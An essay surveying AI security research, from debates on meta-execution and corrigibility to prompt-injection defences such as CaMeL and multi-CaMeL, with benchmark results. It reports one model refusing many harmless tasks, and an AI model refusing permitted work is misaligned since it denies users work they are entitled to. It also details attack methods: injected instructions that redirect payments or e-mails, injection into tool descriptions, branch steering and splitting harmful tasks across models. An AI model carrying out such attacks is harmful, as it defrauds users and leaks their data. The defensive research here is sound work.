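Dai asked for a demonstration on a 20-word sentence that begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and says that they couldn't sit still. The sentence may mean that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the undisciplined children as a group were. Christiano's procedure tries every way of dividing the sentence in two, asks what each part might mean, and ranks the combinations by plausibility. He admitted that the system would have to go much deeper to find the second reading, perhaps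 by searching a large database for similar expressions.

He also said that the whole tree would be exponentially slow. A 20-word sentence contains only 210 different phrases, but a system that analysed each phrase again each time it came up would need more than a billion calls.

Translating this way also requires knowledge of linguistics, which ordinary translation systems don't need because they learn directly from pairs of sentences. Dai pointed out that linguistics may be harder for a model to learn than translation, so a system that splits its tasks could fall behind its competitors. Christiano agreed that this is a general restriction on iterated amplification.

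Dai's more serious point for security was that the same problem affects helpfulness. A person trying to help somebody relies on knowledge about people that she can't put into words. Copies that see only fragments would take requests too literally and miss ambiguities. They could consult people outside the system, but a long consultation exposes those people to manipulation, and a short one leaves out much of what the copies need to know. Dai saw no clear way to learn corrigibility safely.

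Christiano replied that an agent can misunderstand its users and still be corrigible, as long as it doesn't try to escape correction, and that its understanding should improve with amplification. Dai then said he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano still called Dai's objection reasonable but not decisive, and granted that a small set of basic reasoning steps couldn't reliably detect ambiguity.

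An attacker can profit from a copy's misunderstanding as well as from its hostility, so the distinction between the two is less helpful here. If an attacker forges a letter requesting payment to "the usual account" but gives their own account number, an overly literal copy may pay them while trying its best to help. By Christiano's definition, an input on which the system fails to do even roughly what its users want counts as an attack. Splitting the input could therefore protect the copies against manipulation while making it easier to steal from the system's users.

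### Mistakes in the splitting itself

Dai compared meta-execution to programming, because somebody has to break a task into smaller ones and can get it wrong. The result will then be wrong even if every copy answers its own question perfectly. If copies of one model do the splitting, they may make the same mistake every time.

These mistakes are hard to correct afterwards. When an ordinary neural network produces a bad translation, training can adjust all the parts that contributed to it. In a huge tree of questions, it is not obvious which answers were responsible. Another participant in the discussion suggested starting from the correct translation and asking, at each branch, which of the answers below would have to change. Dai replied that the fault might lie in the branch itself, and that several different changes might each explain the error.

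Rerunning the task with different random choices helps only if some of those choices avoid the mistake. Dai asked what would happen if linguists in general were wrong about some technique. Everyone who taught the system to split sentences would then share the mistake. This is another form of the independence objection, in which the shared weakness is in the method, not the copies.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

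Yudkowsky objected that a group may be dangerous even if every member is well-meaning and none has been deceived. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person in a room knows no Chinese but produces sensible Chinese replies by following written rules for handling symbols. The replies might include an order for dinner, but the person's own taste in food would not affect the order. Similarly, good people could carry out the individual steps of a harmful program without understanding what it does.

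Yudkowsky imagined copies that start out knowing only arithmetic and work for a single day, long enough to learn some algebra. If a large group of them somehow invented an advanced method for training neural networks, no member would understand it well enough to tell whether the group was using it to do good or harm.

Christiano replied that his argument rested on combining copies without starting a search for harmful results, not on the idea that good parts make a good whole. He conceded that sensible people could start such a search by accident. For example, one copy might ask what the user wants and receive a description, and another might then ask which behaviour is best according to that description. Each question sounds harmless, but together they can make the group pursue a mistaken guess about the user as if it were certain.

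Christiano recommended asking instead what to do given that this is the best guess so far. A sensible answer may be to check with the user first. But the two questions differ by only a few words, so a copy that splits tasks could easily ask the wrong one. He admitted that the people in the scheme would need some understanding of which kinds of search cause trouble, and that researchers still had to work this out.

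Copies that each see only part of the input can also miss an attack. An intruder might spread his activity over fifty log entries that each look innocent. A copy that reads one entry can't be misled by all fifty together, but it can't notice the pattern either. Some copy has to receive a summary that contains enough of the pattern to reveal the intruder, and the intruder will try to control what goes into that summary.

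### The proposal after 2016

Christiano thought the biggest uncertainty about meta-execution was whether it could work at all. Even if it did, he expected it would be hard to tell whether it made a system more secure.

Christiano suggested two tests with people in the role of the copies. The first would check whether people can evaluate arguments in this abstract way at least as well as they do directly, which Ought's experiment partly addressed. In the second, the experimenters would choose a simple idea and check whether a person could make decisions by meta-execution without ever encountering that idea, even if an adversary wrote the input. The second test is closer to what security requires. Christiano had tried meta-execution in a programming project, and the experience made him more optimistic.

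He later added a note to his 2016 essay saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him, but that meta-execution clearly couldn't work on its own. The note doesn't explain why.

A reader later asked why people so rarely discussed security amplification or meta-execution, having found only one passing mention in three years. The reader wondered whether researchers had decided the problem was unimportant, had found it too hard, or were too few to work on it. The only person who replied described the approach as building a bureaucracy from many well-behaved agents, and doubted that the bureaucracy would necessarily behave well. One element of meta-execution appears in CaMeL, a more recent defence for AI agents, which lets a model plan work on a document without reading it.

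## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides

Some defences for current AI agents split the input more simply than meta-execution does. One model decides what to do without reading anything an attacker could have written, and another reads the untrusted text but cannot act. Both can be copies of the same model.

These defences address prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that a model will read. Suppose an assistant can read and delete its user's e-mail, and a stranger sends a message telling it to delete everything. When the user asks for a summary of the latest mail, the assistant may obey the stranger, because it receives the request and the message as one stream of text and has no reliable way to tell which parts to follow. Every copy of the model has this weakness, so a message that works on one assistant will probably work on others built the same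 way.

### A planner that never sees the mail

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed using a language model in two separate roles. The planner takes the user's request and can use tools. The reader handles untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, called the controller, passes data between them.

If the user requests a summary of the latest e-mail, the planner instructs the controller to fetch the message and store it as VAR1, then to have VAR1 summarized. The controller sends the message to the reader, stores the summary as VAR2, and notifies the planner only that the summary is ready. The planner then instructs the controller to display VAR2, but never receives the text of the e-mail or the summary. Willison allowed the controller to pass the reader's output to the planner only when the reader has to choose from a fixed list of categories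 and the controller has checked that its answer is on the list.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design and built CaMeL to close it, as they describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their example, which Willison (2025) discusses in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, is a request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request like this:

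1. The planner reads the request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the notes and labels them as untrusted.
3. The interpreter gives the notes to the reader, which must reply in a fixed form, such as an e-mail address.
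4. The interpreter stores the reply with the same label as the notes, because the reply came from them.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule, for example that documents may go only to trusted addresses. If the address isn't trusted, it can ask the user for approval.

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling any model that reads them to send him all the user's files. Even if this fools the reader, the reader can't send files, and the program has no step for sending them all. A more effective attack would make the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. In Willison's original design, the document would then go to the attacker, but in CaMeL the rule in the last step catches the substitution.

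The labels record who may read a value as well as where it came from, so a rule can also stop a confidential document from going to a trusted address whose owner shouldn't see it. But no rule can detect that an address is false. If Bob's real address comes from the notes, it has the same label as the attacker's, and the system has to ask the user to approve either one unless Bob is already on a list of trusted contacts. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and that frequent requests for approval wear users down. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) note in *ToolFence* that users accept the vast majority of such requests.

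### Why a shared weakness leaves the plan intact

Let f be the model, with the same weights in both roles. The user's request is u, the untrusted text is d, and q is the question that the planner's program puts to the reader. With r and r′ as the random numbers of the two copies,

plan = f(u, r)

answer = f(q, d, r′).

The attacker's text d appears only in the second line. Even if d defeats every copy that reads it, the planner writes the same program it would have written for a harmless document. The argument doesn't require the copies to differ or to fail independently. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT*, an injection that reaches the reader can only change the value of a variable.

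This is a much stronger position than MELON's, because both of MELON's copies read the attacker's text, so the attacker could write instructions for each.

The argument assumes that the planner's own input is safe, so it fails if somebody tricks the user into pasting an attacker's text into the request. Li, Cao and Xiao found a similar problem with their own defence, which also checks where values come from. In one test task, the user's request gave the attacker's bank account as a new landlord's. The account number came from the user, so checking its source gave no grounds to reject it.

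### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

AgentDojo, a standard test of such defences, has 97 ordinary tasks involving e-mail, banking, workplace chat and travel, and 35 goals an attacker might pursue through injected text. Debenedetti and colleagues claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests support this claim with respect to attacks, but CaMeL left many of the ordinary tasks unfinished.

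Li, Cao and Xiao tested CaMeL with Qwen3-max as both planner and reader. CaMeL reduced the attackers' success rate from 21.2% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.3% to 43.1%. In a timed sample, the average task took 82 seconds instead of six. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Both papers promote defences that compete with CaMeL, and *SecureClaw* had to adapt CaMeL's code to the test, so CaMeL's designers might have got it to complete more tasks.

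Most of the losses occur because the planner has to write the whole program before any model has read the data, and sometimes the data determine what to do next. For example, a website may send a one-time code by e-mail with instructions to enter it on a certain page. An ordinary agent reads the message and follows the instructions. CaMeL can do this only if the planner anticipated the step, because CaMeL treats helpful instructions from outsiders the same way as harmful ones.

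CaMeL did less well in two other tests by Li, Cao and Xiao. Attacks that hid instructions in the descriptions of the agent's tools succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with 38.1% against an undefended agent. CaMeL's planner relies on those descriptions to write its program, so these attacks can reach the copy that decides. Attacks that spread text over many records in a long task succeeded 35.2% of the time, compared with 76.3% without a defence.

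### Secure agents that are insecure together

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* whether CaMeL still works when several agents share a job and each uses it. Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, took part. In one experiment, a coordinating agent could call on a database agent and a messaging agent. All three used GPT-5.2 as both planner and reader. The user asked for a summary of some job applications to be sent to a colleague. The database contained an instruction, planted by the researchers, to e-mail the applicants' details to an outsider as well.

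The planners of the database agent and the coordinator never saw the records, so their programs were unaffected. But the coordinator's program pasted the summary, including text already labelled untrusted, into its message to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats whatever the coordinator sends as a trusted request from its user, so its planner read the planted instruction and added a step that sent the data to the outsider.

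Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this can happen in any system of two or more such agents with at least one untrusted source, if agents can pass on what they find. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides every message between agents into instructions, which may not depend on anything a tool returned, and named values, which carry everything else and which the receiving planner can't see. The interpreter enforces the separation.

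They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents, with 949 attacks for each model and defence.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL in each agent | Attack success, multi-CaMeL | Tasks done, no defence | Tasks done, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks done, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69% | 54% | 53% |
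| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 87% | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76% | 42% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 28% | 13% | 7% |

When CaMeL ran in each agent, every successful attack passed between agents in this way. The newer models lost a smaller share of their tasks, probably because they write better plans. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused many harmless tasks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its completion rate fell only from 91% to 84% under either version of CaMeL.

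GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so in this test CaMeL reduced the number of tasks it completed and had no measurable benefit. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which at least one attack succeeded against every leading model. A model that has learned to ignore injections may still fail against a better one. CaMeL's planner doesn't rely on this learned resistance, because it never receives the injections.

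Safe models can also be combined to cause harm without any injection. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studied users who split a harmful task among several models. A capable model with good safeguards did the difficult steps that looked harmless, and a weaker model with poor safeguards did the easy steps that looked harmful. Together they produced harmful results much more often than either model alone. CaMeL doesn't protect against this because it treats the user as trusted. The result gives practical support to Yudkowsky's objection that a group of well-meaning members can be dangerous. Splitting a task to keep an attack away from the copies can also hide the task's purpose from them.

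### What an attacker can do with false data

CaMeL's program may run as planned and still produce a wrong result. If an injection makes the reader misreport a price or leave a warning out of a summary, the error reaches the user. The interpreter tracks where the summary came from but does not check whether it is accurate.

False data can also determine which steps the program takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a plan with branches for whatever might appear. At each branch the reader answers a question, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter follows the matching branch. An attacker can't add a branch but can design an advertisement that the reader mistakes for a cookie notice. The agent then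 clicks on it and arrives at the attacker's website. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

The more branches a plan has, the more routes an attacker can choose from. A plan with b yes-or-no branches can have up to 2ᵇ routes. Plans for AgentDojo had about four branches on average, which allows at most 16 routes. Plans for operating a computer had about 40, which allows up to about a trillion. The planner wrote every branch, but nobody could check every combination.

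Rules are also harder to write for such agents, because a click at the same point on the screen might log the user in or delete a file. Foerster and colleagues therefore tried checking the reader's answers against the web page's underlying code, or asking a different model to confirm them, and they designed attacks against each check. The second check depends on whether the two models share a weakness, because both have to judge what the attacker put on the screen. The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard test of computer use.

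The interpreter's labels also have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL can lose track of information when a program does *not* take a branch. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a private letter mentions an illness. If the letter doesn't mention one, the value keeps its trusted label, even though anyone who sees it learns something about the letter. One such answer reveals little, but CaMeL retries programs that fail, and failures can also reveal information. If each of 20 attempts revealed one independent yes-or-no answer, together they would be enough to pick out one possibility in a million. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the wider problem to Python, the language the planner writes in, because several of its features make it hard to guarantee where information will flow.

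Programmers can at least repair faults of this kind in ordinary code. They can also inspect a plan before it runs, as Nikolaou and colleagues do with CaMeLoT. CaMeLoT turns the planner's program into a diagram of every order in which the steps could occur and checks the diagram against rules about the whole job. For example, a company might require approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT rejects the plan at the start and reports to the planner which sequence of steps would break the rule. Because it simplifies loops, it may also reject some safe plans.

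### Decisions that depend on the text itself

Like a pointer in meta-execution, a variable name in CaMeL lets a model direct work on text it hasn't seen. But in meta-execution the copies decide which pointers to follow and what to write to each other, and an attacker might influence those decisions. In CaMeL, ordinary code makes those decisions. The interpreter doesn't take instructions from the data it handles, so an attacker would have to find a bug in the interpreter to influence them.

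CaMeL achieves this by not trying to protect the reader, which may receive the attacker's whole document at once. Meta-execution is more ambitious because it is meant to protect every copy and produce a sound judgment from the group.

The difference matters when the user wants a judgment. Suppose she asks her assistant to sign a contract if the terms are fair. The planner can write a program that signs if the reader classifies the terms as fair. But the other party drafted the contract, and a single wrong classification would get it signed. A rule could require the user's approval before signing, but then she has to judge the contract herself. A vote among a hundred readers would bring back the original objection, because they would all read the same contract. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, quoted in Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), say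 the defences they describe work by preventing agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

To protect the judgment as well, a system would have to split up the reading. Ought's experiment with film reviews shows how much accuracy can be lost this way, even without a determined attacker. Its judges assessed 65% of the claims correctly when the argument consisted only of quotations. Adding a level of smaller claims raised this to 69%, a gain of about two claims, which Ought says doesn't show a real difference.

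The judges also tended to believe what they read. For most steps their average rating was above 50%, even when the claim was false. The 69% result depended on rejecting any step whose lowest rating was about 23% or less, which gave the most sceptical judge something close to a veto. When Ought instead required the median rating to exceed 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. Adding more judges with the same tendency to believe would not have fixed the problem.

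A veto keeps out false claims but also rejects some true ones. Two-level arguments had about four steps, and every step had to pass. If each step of a sound argument has an 80% chance of passing, the whole argument passes only 41% of the time, which is close to the share of true claims that Ought's judges accepted. CaMeL's security measures similarly reduce the number of tasks it completes.

Even these results may overstate how well the method works. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and picked claims that suited a two-level argument. Some judges also saw more than one step of the same argument, although Ought tried to prevent this.

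Some of the failures came from the splitting. A reviewer may spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film experimental without using the word, and no short quotation conveys this. The experts who argued against a claim could only quote the review, so they couldn't point out that evidence was missing. Contracts can present the same problems, since one may be unfair because it leaves out a protection, or because two clauses many pages apart are unfair together though each looks reasonable alone.
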